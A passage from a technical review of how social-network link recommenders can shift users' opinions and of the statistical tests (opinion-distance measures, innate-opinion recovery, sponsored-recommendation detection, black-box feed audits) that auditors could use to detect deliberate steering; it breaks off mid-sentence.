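Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, reached a much more reassuring result with the same opinion model and data from the same two networks. The main difference is that their recommenders add links and take nothing away. They define conflict as polarization plus disagreement, and prove that a new link of strength 1 between users i and j changes it by

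−(z_i − z_j)² / (1 + r_ij)

where r_ij is a measure of how far apart the two users are in the network. Since r_ij is never negative, a new link can't increase conflict. In the ring of six, users 1 and 3 express opinions that differ by 0.25, and r is 0.75. Linking them therefore lowers conflict by 0.0625/1.75, or 0.036, from 0.333 to 0.298.

The formula also shows that conflict falls most when a new link joins people who are close in the network but disagree. Friend-of-friend suggestions already favour people who are close, so a relevant suggestion can reduce conflict too.

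To see how often this happens, Wang and Kleinberg compared 13 methods. They hid 100 real links from each network and mixed them with 100 to 1,000 unlinked pairs of users. Each method then distributed a fixed amount of link strength across the mixture. Only the real links took effect, because Wang and Kleinberg assumed that users accept only relevant suggestions. Each method's score was the resulting fall in conflict as a share of the largest possible fall.

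Twelve of the methods were ordinary recommenders. On Reddit, a neural network called R-GCN scored as high as 0.95 in the easiest setting, while the Jaccard index, which measures how much two users' lists of friends overlap, mostly stayed below 0.2. Some, but not all, of the more accurate recommenders reduced conflict more. The thirteenth method minimized conflict and ignored relevance. It was the worst at finding real links, but it usually reduced conflict the most because the few real links it found were very effective.

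Wang and Kleinberg suggest that links recommended for engagement may provoke less conflict than people feared. This is fair, but their experiment could not have found a harmful recommender, because every link that took effect was bound to lower conflict or leave it unchanged. Real users have limited time, and someone who reads a new friend's posts may read fewer of an old friend's. That is closer to Chitra and Musco's model, in which giving more attention to one contact means giving less to others.

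In this model, Wang and Kleinberg define unhappiness as disagreement plus the sum of users' squared distances from their innate opinions. They prove that conflict and unhappiness always add up to the same total, so a link that lowers conflict by 0.036 raises unhappiness by 0.036. If unhappy users leave, a platform that optimizes only for engagement may not keep recommending the links that reduce conflict most.

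### Suggesting people with friends in common

When new contacts replace old ones, a recommender can divide a population without using any information about opinions. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, simulated a recommender that links users who share many contacts. Tight-knit communities formed, which could maintain different opinions because they had little contact with one another. This did not require users to avoid disagreement. In a summary for the UvA Institute for Advanced Study in Amsterdam, Santos and colleagues say that current recommenders probably favour people with many shared friends. They also found that linking people with few shared contacts made opinions more moderate in simulated populations where some users move towards the views of opponents they meet and others move away from them.

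Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, extended this model to recommenders that also match people by opinion. The probability that user i gets user j as a new friend is

ρH_ij + (1 − ρ)S_ij

S_ij is roughly proportional to the number of friends i and j share, raised to the power η. H_ij is roughly proportional to the distance between their opinions, raised to the power −β. Larger exponents make the recommender favor the top candidates more strongly. With η = 1, a candidate with four shared friends is about twice as likely to be chosen as one with two, and with η = 3 about eight times as likely. A little noise gives everyone else some chance. The weight ρ runs from 0, where only shared friends count, to 1, where only opinions do.

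At each step, every user gains one friend and drops an old one at random. Then all opinions change at once:

x_i(t+1) = 0.99x_i(t) + 0.1 × (average of tanh(0.3x_j(t)) over i's friends)

The 0.99 makes an opinion fade slowly towards neutral if nobody talks about the subject. The function tanh levels off for large values, which limits the influence of friends with extreme views. With these numbers, everyone ends up agreeing if the network is connected and its links either stay fixed or change at random. Any lasting division must therefore come from the way the recommender picks links.

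Both kinds of similarity divided the population once the exponents were high enough. With η = β = 3 and ρ = 0.75, so that opinions mattered most, two camps of about equal size formed and the average opinion stayed near zero. With ρ = 0.25, so that shared friends mattered most, one large majority faced many small opposing groups, and the average moved to one side.

An outside observer could easily mistake this one-sided shift for targeted steering. The equations are symmetric between the two sides, so which side gains the majority is random. This would be obvious over many runs, but a real platform has only one history, so a drift in its users' opinions would not by itself show whether anyone had chosen the direction.

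When Dantas Franco and colleagues added a weak preference for shared friends to a strong preference for similar opinions, the network stayed connected and opinions were less extreme than with opinion matching alone.

*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) reports that restricting new links to friends of friends broke the model's network into more pieces. Its 100 users each hold one of two opinions, split evenly at the start. At each step, one user either copies a random contact's opinion or swaps a contact for someone like-minded. Two large camps tended to form when users could choose anyone like-minded, but many small groups formed when they could choose only among friends of friends. In networks that were tightly clustered at the start, these small groups most commonly had about 8% of the users each. Users in this model want like-minded contacts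 with or without a recommender, so the recommender mainly affects the size and number of the groups.

### Starting conditions and unfollowing

The same recommender can have opposite effects on different networks. In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2022) generated networks of 400 users that differed in how often people agreed with their community and how separate the communities were. They tested the Jaccard index, two methods based on random walks through the network (personalized PageRank and SALSA, which Twitter used), and an idealized recommender that matched people by opinion. Whenever users accepted a suggestion, they unfollowed somebody at random.

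Cinus and colleagues ran each combination 500 times with two models of opinion. In the bounded confidence model, users move a fifth of the way towards another person's opinion if the two opinions are less than 0.2 apart, and otherwise ignore it. In the other model, users try to find out whether a claim is true by sharing test results, like doctors trying a new drug.

They measured echo chambers by the correlation between users' opinions and the average opinion of the accounts they follow. All the recommenders increased this correlation when most people shared their community's opinion and the communities still had many links between them. When fewer people shared their community's opinion, the effect was small and sometimes negative. In networks already split into separate communities, the random-walk methods could weaken echo chambers, because they suggested more distant users and so mixed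 the communities.

A second measure tracks how rarely a random walk crosses from one side of an issue to the other. By this measure, the random-walk methods increased polarization in nearly all networks. In one set of runs with personalized PageRank, the correlation fell by 0.03 while the second measure rose by 0.13, so the same simulation is evidence for or against the recommender depending on the measure used.

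The setting for whom users unfollow mattered far more than most others. The table shows how personalized PageRank changed the correlation in the bounded confidence model, compared with no recommender.

| Starting network | Unfollowing at random | Unfollowing mostly those who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Few share their community's opinion, communities mixed | −0.03 | +0.64 |
| Few share it, communities separate | −0.02 | +0.39 |
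| Most share it, communities mixed | +0.08 | +0.76 |
| Most share it, communities separate | 0.00 | +0.08 |

The right-hand column overstates what the recommender does. Users in this model unfollow people only after accepting a suggestion, so links never change in the runs without a recommender. The comparison therefore counts the effects of users' own intolerance as effects of the recommender. The recommender's measured effect would be smaller against a baseline in which people also found and dropped contacts by themselves. Varying how readily individual users accepted suggestions made almost no difference as long as the average stayed the same.

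### Which comes first

Models can also differ on timing. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, asked whether a network sorts itself by opinion before or after opinions split. In their model, 500 users have opinions between −1 and 1 and follow about 15 accounts each. At each step, users see posts from those accounts and up to ten recommended posts. They ignore posts that are 0.45 or more from their own opinion, and move their opinion a fraction α of the way towards the average opinion in the rest. With probability q, they also replace an account whose post they ignored with one whose recommended post they accepted. This recommender is partly a feed, as on X, because its posts can influence users who never follow the accounts that wrote them.

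To describe the order of events, Zhao and colleagues use a pathway index:

I_w = ∫ I_h dI_p

I_h measures how far links connect like-minded people, and I_p measures how far the opinions of the whole population have clustered. Both run from about 0 to 1. I_w measures which happens first, from 0 if opinions cluster completely before the links change to 1 if the links are fully sorted before opinions start to cluster. I_w values of 0.6 or more count as segregation before polarization.

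The simulations covered 1,024 combinations of settings, with 36 runs of each. When social influence and the replacement of contacts were about equally strong, recommending posts close to a user's opinion tended to produce segregation first, while recommending people with shared contacts more typically produced polarization first. In some cases where influence was much stronger, opinion-based recommendations had the reverse effect. The order could also change while the recommender stayed the same. With random recommendations and q = 0.025, polarization came first when α was 0.05, but segregation came first when users changed their minds ten times more slowly.

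An early check could therefore mislead an investigator in either direction. The network might already be segregated when opinions have barely moved, or opinions might have split while the links still look ordinary. Early segregation also doesn't reliably predict a split in opinions. Populations that segregated first nearly always reached a consensus when users couldn't repost, but many ended up polarized when they could.

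### What a shift says about intent

Much of the disagreement among these models comes from assumptions that an outsider could not check on a real platform. One such assumption is how people respond to each other. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* (2026) cites earlier work by Mäs and Bischofberger, who found that whether personalization polarizes people depends largely on the opinion model. The average opinion can shift in the model of Dantas Franco and colleagues but not in Chitra and Musco's version of Friedkin–Johnsen, so Chitra and Musco could not have found a shift. Results vary even with a single opinion model. In *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021) combined DeGroot opinions with real Twitter networks and found that some recommendation principles increased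 polarization while others reduced it.

All of these models also represent persuasion with arithmetic rules, which, as Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues point out, leave out what people say to each other. Field evidence on opinions is even more limited. *Consensus or conflict*, a 2026 review of recommender research, found more evidence about the conditions for polarization, such as what people see, than about changes in their attitudes. The simulations are therefore better at showing how opinions could shift without intent than at predicting how much they will shift on a given platform.

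A shift in opinion after a recommendation does not by itself show that the platform is steering users. In the ring of six under DeGroot, six of the nine possible new friendships connect people who share a friend. Four of these raise the consensus value from 0.333 to 0.357, and two lower it to 0.286. A recommender that picks friends of friends at random will raise the value two times out of three. A platform that wants to raise it, but recommends only friends of friends so that its suggestions look normal, will raise it every time. An investigator who initially considers the two equally likely and then sees a rise to 0.357 should increase the probability of targeted steering only from 50% to 60%.

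Five such rises in five separate rings would bring it to 88%, but only if the ordinary recommender's effects were independent across rings. On a real platform they may not be. If one party's supporters happen to have more friends in common, a friend-of-friend recommender could favour them on every issue and in every election. So a population that has polarized or moved towards one side is not in itself evidence of intent, even if the recommender demonstrably caused the change.

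## Tests that look for steering in users' opinions

An investigator with opinion records from several dates can look for changes that ordinary social influence would not explain. Amelkin and Singh needed such a test for their defensive use of link recommendations, because a platform has to notice an attack on its users' opinions before it can undo it. They left this step to existing methods, which range from watching the average opinion for sudden jumps to comparing each change with a model of how opinions spread. These methods were not designed to detect steering by the platform itself, and they can miss much of what it could do with links.

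### The distance between two dates

In *A Distance Measure for the Analysis of Polar Opinion Dynamics*, Amelkin, Singh and Bogdanov (2015) proposed Social Network Distance, which compares users' opinions on two dates. It scores each user as +1 (for a proposal), −1 (against it) or 0 (neutral). The distance is large when the change in opinions is unlikely to have spread through the network.

The measure adapts earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one set of piles of earth into another. Work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it moves. In the social version, each supporter at the earlier date sends out one unit of support, and each supporter at the later date receives one. Opposition moves separately in the same way.

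The penalty for moving an opinion depends on the route it takes through the network and on the opinions of the people along the way. In the 2019 journal version, Amelkin, Bogdanov and Singh set the penalty for a link at 5 if the sender holds the opinion and the receiver doesn't oppose it, 40 if the sender is neutral, and 1,000 if either of them holds the opposite opinion. Suppose Ana supports a proposal, Cleo starts to support it, and only Ben connects them. If Ben is neutral, the total penalty for the route from Ana to Cleo is 5 + 40 = 45. If Ben opposes the proposal, the total is 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000, so Cleo's change of mind is much more surprising.

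More people may voice an opinion at the later date than at the earlier one. Ordinary earth mover's distance doesn't count these extra people, so Amelkin and colleagues add reserve piles next to each cluster of users, in proportion to how many of them already hold the opinion. A new supporter then adds little to the distance in a cluster full of supporters and more in a cluster that has none. The final distance is the average of the distance from the earlier date to the later one and the distance back.

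To find anomalies, an analyst computes the distance between each pair of consecutive dates, divides it by the number of users who voice an opinion, and looks for spikes. Amelkin and colleagues score each distance d_t against its neighbours:

S_t = |(d_t − d_(t−1)) + (d_t − d_(t+1))|

If the distances are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, the middle one scores 1.2. If they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the middle one scores zero, although opinions are changing in less and less likely ways. A platform that steered at a constant or steadily increasing rate would therefore not stand out. The score also depends on the next date's distance, so the latest change can't be scored until then.

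### What the distance detected

Amelkin and colleagues tested the measure on an artificial network of 30,000 users over 300 dates. Normally, a neutral user who got the chance to form an opinion took one from their contacts with probability 0.08 and picked one at random with probability 0.001. In 30 of the transitions between dates, these probabilities were 0.07 and 0.011, so just as many people formed opinions but more of the opinions came from outside the network.

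Social Network Distance caught 83% of these anomalies at a false alarm rate of up to 30%. The next best method, which counts how many users have changed their opinion, caught 40%. With about 270 normal transitions, a 30% rate means about 81 false alarms alongside 25 real detections. An analyst who checked only the top of the ranking could find six anomalies, a fifth of the total, without any false alarms. Amelkin and colleagues chose the link costs according to how well the measure performed in its applications, so these results may be better than they would be on new data.

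Amelkin and colleagues also applied the measure to 10,000 Twitter users and their political tweets from May 2008 to August 2011, in three-month periods. On the topic of Barack Obama, it rose noticeably in two periods when simpler measures did not. They link one rise to the economic stimulus bill and the other to the Affordable Care Act, both of which divided Congress along party lines. The match with the stimulus bill is loose, since the House voted on it in January 2009 and the rise came between May and November. The Twitter data contained no known manipulation, so the results show that the measure responds to divisive periods but not that it can detect steering.

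The artificial anomalies are also quite different from link steering. They are opinions that arrive from outside the network, whereas a recommender changes who hears from whom, and opinions then spread between contacts as usual. The measure treats that kind of spread as normal.

### Matching changes to an attacker's best plan

Amelkin and Singh also suggest testing whether the observed changes match the solution of an influence-maximization problem. In that problem, an attacker with a limited budget chooses the users whose change of opinion would change other users' opinions the most.

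In the DeGroot model, raising user j's opinion from x_j to 1 raises the consensus value by π_j(1 − x_j), where π_j is j's influence weight. If each user has a price, the attacker must choose the users who together raise the consensus most within a budget. This is a 0–1 knapsack problem, because each user is either targeted or not. If all users have the same price, the best targets are those with the highest π_j(1 − x_j). With Ana and Ben at 0 and Cleo at 1, targeting Ben raises the consensus by 0.429 and targeting Ana raises it by 0.286. Targeting Cleo has no effect because her opinion is already 1.

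Such an attack would mainly change the minds of influential users whose opinions could still shift a long way. An investigator could test for this by comparing the rise in the consensus value with the largest rise that the same number of users could have produced. If 50 users changed their minds and produced 95% of the maximum rise, while 50 randomly chosen users would typically produce 10%, coincidence would be a poor explanation.

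There appears to be no published test of this idea. Amelkin and Singh's simulated attackers pick users at random, which would not produce the signature. Simulations usually start with a manipulation and work out its effect. *Digital Persuasion* (2026), for example, changes the opinions of either influential or random users in a Friedkin–Johnsen model and compares the results. Detection instead has to infer a plan from the changes.

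A match would also be hard to interpret. Journalists and politicians are influential on many networks. They may react to news before others do, and campaigners openly court them, so their opinions could change early without any steering by the platform. A platform that steered through links might leave a similar pattern, since the most effective links go to central users, whose opinions would then be among the first to change. But the knapsack solution describes a platform that changes opinions directly. To detect steering through links, the investigator would have to compare the new links, rather than the changed opinions, with the platform's best choice of links.

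### Recovering innate opinions

Under the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an analyst who knows the network can infer users' private, or innate, opinions from the ones they express. *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries* (Jalan and Papachristou, 2026) uses this to detect users who act on a false innate opinion. A campaigner whose true opinion is 0.7 might behave as if it were 0.9 to pull contacts closer to 0.7.

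When users give equal importance to their own innate opinion and to social influence, the recovered innate opinion of user i is

s_i = z_i + Σ_j w_ij(z_i − z_j)

where z_i and w_ij again stand for expressed opinions and link strengths. In other words, the analyst takes the expressed opinion and adds back the pull of each contact. In the three-person network, Cleo ends up expressing 0.625 and Ben 0.25, so Cleo's recovered opinion is 0.625 + 0.375 = 1, which is correct.

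Jalan and Papachristou then apply a one-sample t-test. It compares the average of the recovered opinions with the average the analyst would expect, perhaps from historical data:

t = (recovered average − expected average) / (standard deviation / √n)

Here n is the number of users. If t is farther from zero than chance would likely produce, the test reports manipulation.

In simulations on the Twitter and Reddit networks that Chitra and Musco had used, the test raised no false alarms and missed no manipulations in five runs at the usual 5% significance level. But Jalan and Papachristou gave the test the exact network and the true average innate opinion. Without manipulation, the recovered average then equals the expected average and t is exactly zero, so a false alarm was impossible.

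In practice, an analyst would have to estimate the expected average, and a small error could trigger the test. If opinions have a standard deviation of 0.2, a difference of about 0.017 between the observed and expected averages is enough to trigger it on the Twitter network's 548 users. With a million users, 0.0004 is enough, and the average opinion of almost any population will drift by that much without manipulation. The test can also miss manipulation that pushes users in opposite directions and leaves the average unchanged.

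For Polblogs, whose 1,490 blogs are either liberal or conservative, Jalan and Papachristou recommend instead a chi-squared test, which suits opinions that take only two values. The test compares the number of blogs in each camp with the number expected.

The analyst identifies the misleading users with robust regression, which fits a formula to the data but, unlike ordinary regression, sets aside the points that fit worst. The analyst describes each user by numbers that summarize their community or position in the network, and assumes that honest innate opinions are a linear function of these numbers. The suspects are the users whose recovered opinions are furthest from the fitted ones. The analyst has to specify the number of suspects in advance.

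Jalan and Papachristou prove that, in a network with two communities, this method identifies every misleading user if such users number less than one-seventeenth of the larger community. They also report high balanced accuracy (the average of the share of misleading users caught and the share of honest users cleared) in tests where 5% to 20% of all users misled the others.

These methods are meant to help a platform catch dishonest users. If the platform itself steers opinion through links, no user is misreporting anything, so there are no dishonest users for the regression to identify.

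### The blind spot

A two-user example shows why the t-test would fail against link steering. This conclusion follows from the Friedkin–Johnsen formulas, but Jalan and Papachristou do not report it.

Two users have innate opinions of 1 and 0 and no link between them, so they express 1 and 0. The platform persuades them to become friends, which creates a link of strength 1. Each now expresses the average of their own innate opinion and the other's expressed opinion. Their expressed opinions settle at 2/3 and 1/3, since 2/3 is halfway between 1 and 1/3, and 1/3 is halfway between 0 and 2/3.

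An auditor who uses the new network calculates innate opinions of 2/3 + (2/3 − 1/3) = 1 for the first user and 1/3 + (1/3 − 2/3) = 0 for the second. Both values are correct, so the auditor sees nothing wrong, although the platform has moved each user's expressed opinion by a third of the scale.

| | First user | Second user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate opinion | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expressed before the link | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
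| Expressed after the link | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Recovered using the new network | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Recovered using the old network | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.5 |

The auditor can detect the effect only by comparing the new network with the old one or with some other baseline. Even then, a t-test does not detect it, because the average opinion is 0.5 in every row. Mutual links cannot change that average when all users are equally open to influence. The auditor would have to compare users one by one or measure the spread of opinions.

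A better procedure would be to use the new network to recover users' innate opinions, then calculate what they would have expressed on the baseline network. In the example, this gives 1 and 0, and the difference from 2/3 and 1/3 is the estimated effect of the link. The baseline has to include friendships that would have formed without the recommendations.

This estimate depends on the model being right. If the two new friends ignored each other and went on expressing 1 and 0, the formula would give innate opinions of 2 and −1. Those values are outside the scale, so the auditor would notice the mistake. In a large network, where a new friend is one of many, the same mistake could produce plausible numbers.

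Social Network Distance depends on the choice of network in the same way. Suppose Ana supports the proposal, Ben opposes it and Cleo is neutral. Ana's support can reach Cleo only at a cost of 2,000 before the platform introduces them, and at a cost of 5 afterward. If Cleo then comes to support the proposal, the change looks ordinary on the new network and extraordinary on the old one. It would look just as extraordinary on the old network if Ana and Cleo had met without the platform's help. Amelkin and colleagues mention using the earlier network when the order of the dates is known, and leave to future work a measure that tracks changes in both links and opinions.

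### Individuals can move while the population stays still

Opinion polls can track a population's views without any information about the network. Most polls compare one sample of people with a different sample at a later date, and they can miss large changes.

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, studied this in a model where users see recommended content and have no links with one another. A user's next opinion is

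x_(k+1) = αx_0 + βx_k + (1 − α − β)u_k

where x_0 is the user's initial opinion, x_k the current one and u_k the recommendation. The weights α and β determine how strongly the user holds on to the initial opinion and the current one.

In the simplest case, the system gives each user one random recommendation and repeats it forever. Suppose initial opinions and recommendations both follow a bell curve with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.2. If α is zero, users gradually move from their initial opinions to whatever the system recommends. The final distribution of opinions is identical to the initial one, but the typical user has moved by 0.28, as far as if users had swapped opinions at random.

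Steering is easier to detect when people hold on to their initial opinions. If these make up half of each user's final opinion, the standard deviation falls from 0.2 to about 0.14, which a good poll could pick up. Lanzetti and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with more varied recommendations. When α was small, the settings that moved individuals most tended to change the population's distribution least, but this tendency weakened as α increased.

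A panel survey, which questions the same people each time, can detect changes of opinion that cancel out in ordinary polls. Suppose 500 people support a proposal and 500 oppose it, and then 200 on each side switch. Separate polls before and after would both show an even split, but a panel would show that 40% of people had changed their minds.

Such a reshuffle leaves the opinion distribution unchanged, so it isn't steering in itself, but it can lead to steering if some users have more influence than others. If Ben and Cleo swapped starting opinions in the three-person DeGroot network, a poll would still show one supporter in three, but the consensus value would rise from 0.286 to 0.429 because Ben has more influence than Cleo.

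Lanzetti and colleagues' result shows that a stable poll cannot rule out a large effect on individuals. But the result is about recommended content, so it doesn't show that link recommendations would change individuals' opinions this much without changing the poll results.

### Errors in reading opinions

All the network tests above need an opinion for each user, but platforms rarely ask users for one. For this reason, *Optimal policy design for decision problems under social influence* (2024) treats people's opinions as hidden. Jalan and Papachristou suggest estimating expressed opinions from the sentiment of users' posts, while Amelkin and colleagues assume that numerical opinions are already available.

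People can express the same sentiment about something but hold opposite opinions. One person may call a climate bill terrible because it goes too far, and another because it doesn't go far enough. *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (Gurukar, Ajwani and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares what people feel about specific things they mention. Its measure was up to 20% more accurate than measures based on similar wording, stance or sentiment.

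Even modest errors in expressed opinions can badly distort the recovered innate opinions. With links of strength 1, the recovery formula multiplies an error in a user's own expressed opinion by one plus the number of contacts. Users in the Reddit network have about 32 contacts on average, so an error of 0.05 becomes about 1.65, which is larger than the full 0-to-1 opinion scale. Many of these errors cancel in the average, but they increase the standard deviation and make the t-test more likely to miss real manipulation. They would affect the robust regression more, because it evaluates users individually.

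Errors in the network also distort the recovered opinions. If the auditor overlooks a link of strength 1, the recovered opinions of the two people it connects are each off by the difference between the opinions they express. An outside auditor would seldom know the network, but *Speaking of Opinions* (2026), a comparison of models of opinion manipulation, notes that most work on choosing the most influential people or links assumes a known one.

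Many users also say nothing about politics. To test how well their distance measure could infer missing opinions, Amelkin and colleagues hid the opinions of 20 Twitter users at a time and predicted them from the rest of the network. The predictions were right 75.6% of the time, more often than those of any other method they tried. But if a quarter of the labels on each side are wrong, a real shift of 10 percentage points will look like a shift of 5.

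A classifier that infers opinions from posts can hide a real shift if its errors stay constant. Its errors can also change over time, for instance when it misreads new slang or a new political slogan, and this can look like a shift in opinion. The recommender may also change who posts. If people post less about politics once they have more friends who disagree with them, the recorded opinions will change even if nobody changes their mind.

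### News and other explanations

Even an accurate record of opinions would not show what caused a shift. Amelkin and colleagues used political events to explain the spikes they found in the Twitter data, but an investigator who suspected the platform could have taken the same spikes as evidence of steering. Steering would be most valuable in periods such as the weeks before an election, which are also full of speeches, advertising and news.

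Opinions may never settle, even when outside influences are weak. In the model of *Optimal policy design for decision problems under social influence*, these influences can't override people's initial leanings, but they keep opinions fluctuating indefinitely. An analyst has to know the usual size of these fluctuations before calling a change abnormal, and the past data used to estimate it may already include the effects of the same recommender.

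Comparing users who received the suspected recommendations with similar users who didn't, over the same period, can remove much of the effect of news. If support for a proposal rises from 40% to 48% in the first group and from 40% to 47% in the second, seven of the eight points probably have another cause. The remaining point may understate the recommender's effect, because users in the first group can influence those in the second. This comparison requires records of what the platform recommended to whom, so opinion records alone are not enough.

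## Tests that look for steering in the recommendations

An auditor who has a record of a platform's recommendations can test them for steering without asking users what they believe. The auditor usually starts with a null hypothesis, which describes how the recommender would behave if nothing were wrong, and raises an alarm if the record would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. Most such tests deal with products, videos or posts, so auditors must adapt them for friend suggestions. An alarm shows only that the recommendations are unusual, not that users accepted them or changed their minds.

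### Bad suggestions that keep naming the same items

In *Detecting Sponsored Recommendations* (2015), Krishnasamy, Sen and colleagues asked whether cooperating users could tell that a recommender was mixing unlabelled advertisements with its genuine suggestions. A single user can't tell, because every recommender makes some bad suggestions while it learns people's tastes.

The null hypothesis is that the recommender is objective. It estimates how much each user would like each item, with random errors, and an item with a higher estimate always has at least as good a chance of appearing as one with a lower estimate. The alternative is that some fraction γ of suggestions come from a small pool of favoured items, regardless of the user's taste. The auditor knows neither γ nor the pool, and needs only the suggestions and each user's yes-or-no answer on whether each one was good.

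In every round, each participating user receives one new suggestion and reports whether they liked it. After round t, the auditor counts how many users have received and disliked each item, then adds up the t largest counts. If the total reaches a threshold, the auditor declares the recommender biased. The number of items in the sum grows each round because the auditor doesn't know how big the pool is.

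This separates bias from noise because random bad suggestions are spread across the whole catalogue. Suppose 100 users each receive eight suggestions from a catalogue of 8,728 items, the size of one Krishnasamy and colleagues took from Amazon, and 360 of the 800 suggestions are bad. If the bad suggestions all come from a pool of eight advertisements, the eight worst items receive 360 complaints in total. If an unbiased but inaccurate recommender picked them at random, the eight worst items receive only about 15. When each user would like about 80 items in the catalogue, the more lenient of the two thresholds that Krishnasamy and colleagues tried is about 221 in round eight, far above 15 and far below 360. A test based on average satisfaction could not distinguish the two cases, because both contain 360 bad suggestions.

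They prove that the probability of a false alarm is at most proportional to the number of rounds divided by the square root of the number of items. The probability of missing a biased recommender falls exponentially as γ or the number of users grows, if the pool is small and few users like what is in it. In simulations with ratings from Amazon and Netflix, 70 to 100 users were enough to detect eight favoured items, but these items were promoted very heavily, making up 35% to 45% of suggestions.

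To apply the test to links, an auditor would replace items with accounts and ask users whether they would want to follow them. The test might catch a platform that recommended the same dozen politicians to everyone. It would probably miss steering by Amelkin and Singh's method, which can shift the consensus value with a few dozen links and doesn't have to recommend any account often. It also fails if users like the suggestions the platform favours, as Krishnasamy and colleagues acknowledge.

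The test could also raise false alarms, because its guarantee assumes that the recommender's errors about different users are independent. A system that overrated celebrities would make the same bad suggestions to many people without anyone intending it. Krishnasamy and colleagues give no guarantee for recommenders that are neither objective nor biased by their definitions, and many real ones may fall into that group.

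### Comparing two users who differ in one respect

A regulator may care more about whether the platform treats users differently than about which items it favours. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, designed an audit for any rule of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for inputs x and x′". One of their examples is a rule that left-leaning and right-leaning users should see similar articles with medical advice on COVID-19. The auditor runs the algorithm on two hypothetical users and compares the results. This is a black-box audit, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs.

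Two feeds are never identical, so the rule needs a definition of "similar". Cen and Shah call two feeds similar if they lead to the same decisions, such as how to vote or whether to get vaccinated. Someone who saw only a reader's decisions should be unable to tell which feed the reader had been given.

The auditor doesn't observe users' decisions, so Cen and Shah consider a hypothetical "most gullible user", who believes whatever the feed implies and brings no other views to it. This user is represented by the minimum-variance unbiased estimator, the most precise way to estimate something from data without systematic error. Stubborn or inattentive users are influenced less by a feed. Cen and Shah prove that, under some restrictive conditions, no user's decisions depend more on the feed than the most gullible user's. If that user would draw the same conclusions from both feeds, the auditor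 doesn't need to check the others.

The audit treats each feed as m items drawn independently from a distribution with unknown parameters θ. The null hypothesis is that θ is the same for both users. The auditor estimates the parameters from each feed, giving θ̃ and θ̃′, and reports a violation if

(m/2)(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ J (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ χ²_r(1 − ε)

Here J is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the parameters can be estimated from the items, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The right-hand side is a cutoff from the chi-squared distribution, where r is the number of parameters and ε is the false-alarm rate the auditor will accept. The false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most ε when the feeds are long. With a single parameter, no other unbiased test detects more violations at that rate.

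The same calculation works for suggested accounts. Suppose a left-leaning and a right-leaning test user each receive 50 suggestions, and the accounts' opinions average 0.45 on the first list and 0.55 on the second. If opinions on each list have a known standard deviation of 0.2, J is 1/0.2² = 25. The statistic is 25 × 0.1² × 25 = 6.25, which exceeds the cutoff of 3.84 for a 5% false-alarm rate, so the platform fails the test.

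### Diversity and the cost to the platform

If the standard deviation in this example were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the statistic would be 2.78 and the platform would pass, even though the averages would still be 0.45 and 0.55. A difference between the lists is harder to infer when they vary more.

Cen and Shah's result on cost depends on this effect. They define the cost of regulation as the most the platform could earn without the rule minus the most it could earn under it, where earnings can be revenue, clicks or anything else the platform maximizes. They prove that this cost can be zero if the supply of content is rich enough, earnings don't depend on every feature of the feed, and the platform can lower the Fisher information enough by changing a feature that doesn't affect earnings. For example, if earnings depended on the average opinion in a feed but not on the spread, the platform could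 keep its most profitable average and add variety until it passed the audit. The audit thus gives platforms a reason to diversify feeds, even though the rule doesn't require diversity.

The assumption that variety doesn't reduce performance seems optimistic for friend suggestions, because people tend to connect with others like themselves (homophily) and would probably accept fewer suggestions from a more varied list. Passing also depends on how much data the auditor collects. With 200 suggestions per user instead of 50, the varied lists score 11.1 and fail. In Cen and Shah's framework, the added variety is still an improvement because someone who reads 50 mixed items is less sure what to conclude from them, but it doesn't remove the difference between the two lists.

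Inputs are also hard to choose when testing link recommendations, because people with different politics usually have different contacts, and those contacts largely determine whom the platform suggests. If the auditor gives the two test users different contacts, an ordinary friend-of-friend recommender may well fail the test. If the auditor keeps the contacts the same and changes only a profile field, the platform may ignore the change.

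Comparing users with each other also can't reveal steering that pushes everyone the same way. A platform that recommended one candidate's account equally to left-wing and right-wing users would pass such a test. To catch this, an auditor has to compare the platform's recommendations with those of a different recommender.

### Comparing the feed with a reference feed

Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, compare each user's filtered feed, which is what the platform actually shows, with a reference feed, which is what it would show if it considered only the user's interests. The platform gives the auditor both feeds in anonymous form.

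Huleihel and Refael model each feed as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next item depends only on the current one. Suppose a feed contains only left-wing and right-wing posts. In the reference feed, a left-wing post is followed by another left-wing post 60% of the time and by a right-wing post 40% of the time. In the filtered feed, the figures are 80% and 20%. The distance between the feeds after a left-wing post is the sum of the differences, 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If the feeds behave identically after a right-wing post, the distance after a right-wing post is 0. The user's score is the larger of the two distances, 0.4.

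V is the average score over all users. The null hypothesis is that V is at most ε₁, a level the regulator tolerates, and the alternative is that V is at least ε₂, a higher level. The test has no guarantees for values in between.

The auditor can't see the probabilities and has to estimate the distances from counts. For each kind of post, the auditor collects equal-sized samples of what came next in the two feeds. If some kind of content appears A times in one sample and B times in the other, it contributes

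(A − B)² − A − B

The subtraction removes what chance would add on average. Counts of 60 and 40 contribute 400 − 100 = 300, while counts of 52 and 48 contribute 16 − 100 = −84. The auditor weights these contributions and adds them across users and kinds of content. A large total indicates a violation.

Huleihel and Refael also bound the data needed. Up to a constant factor, the number of observations per user after each kind of content is

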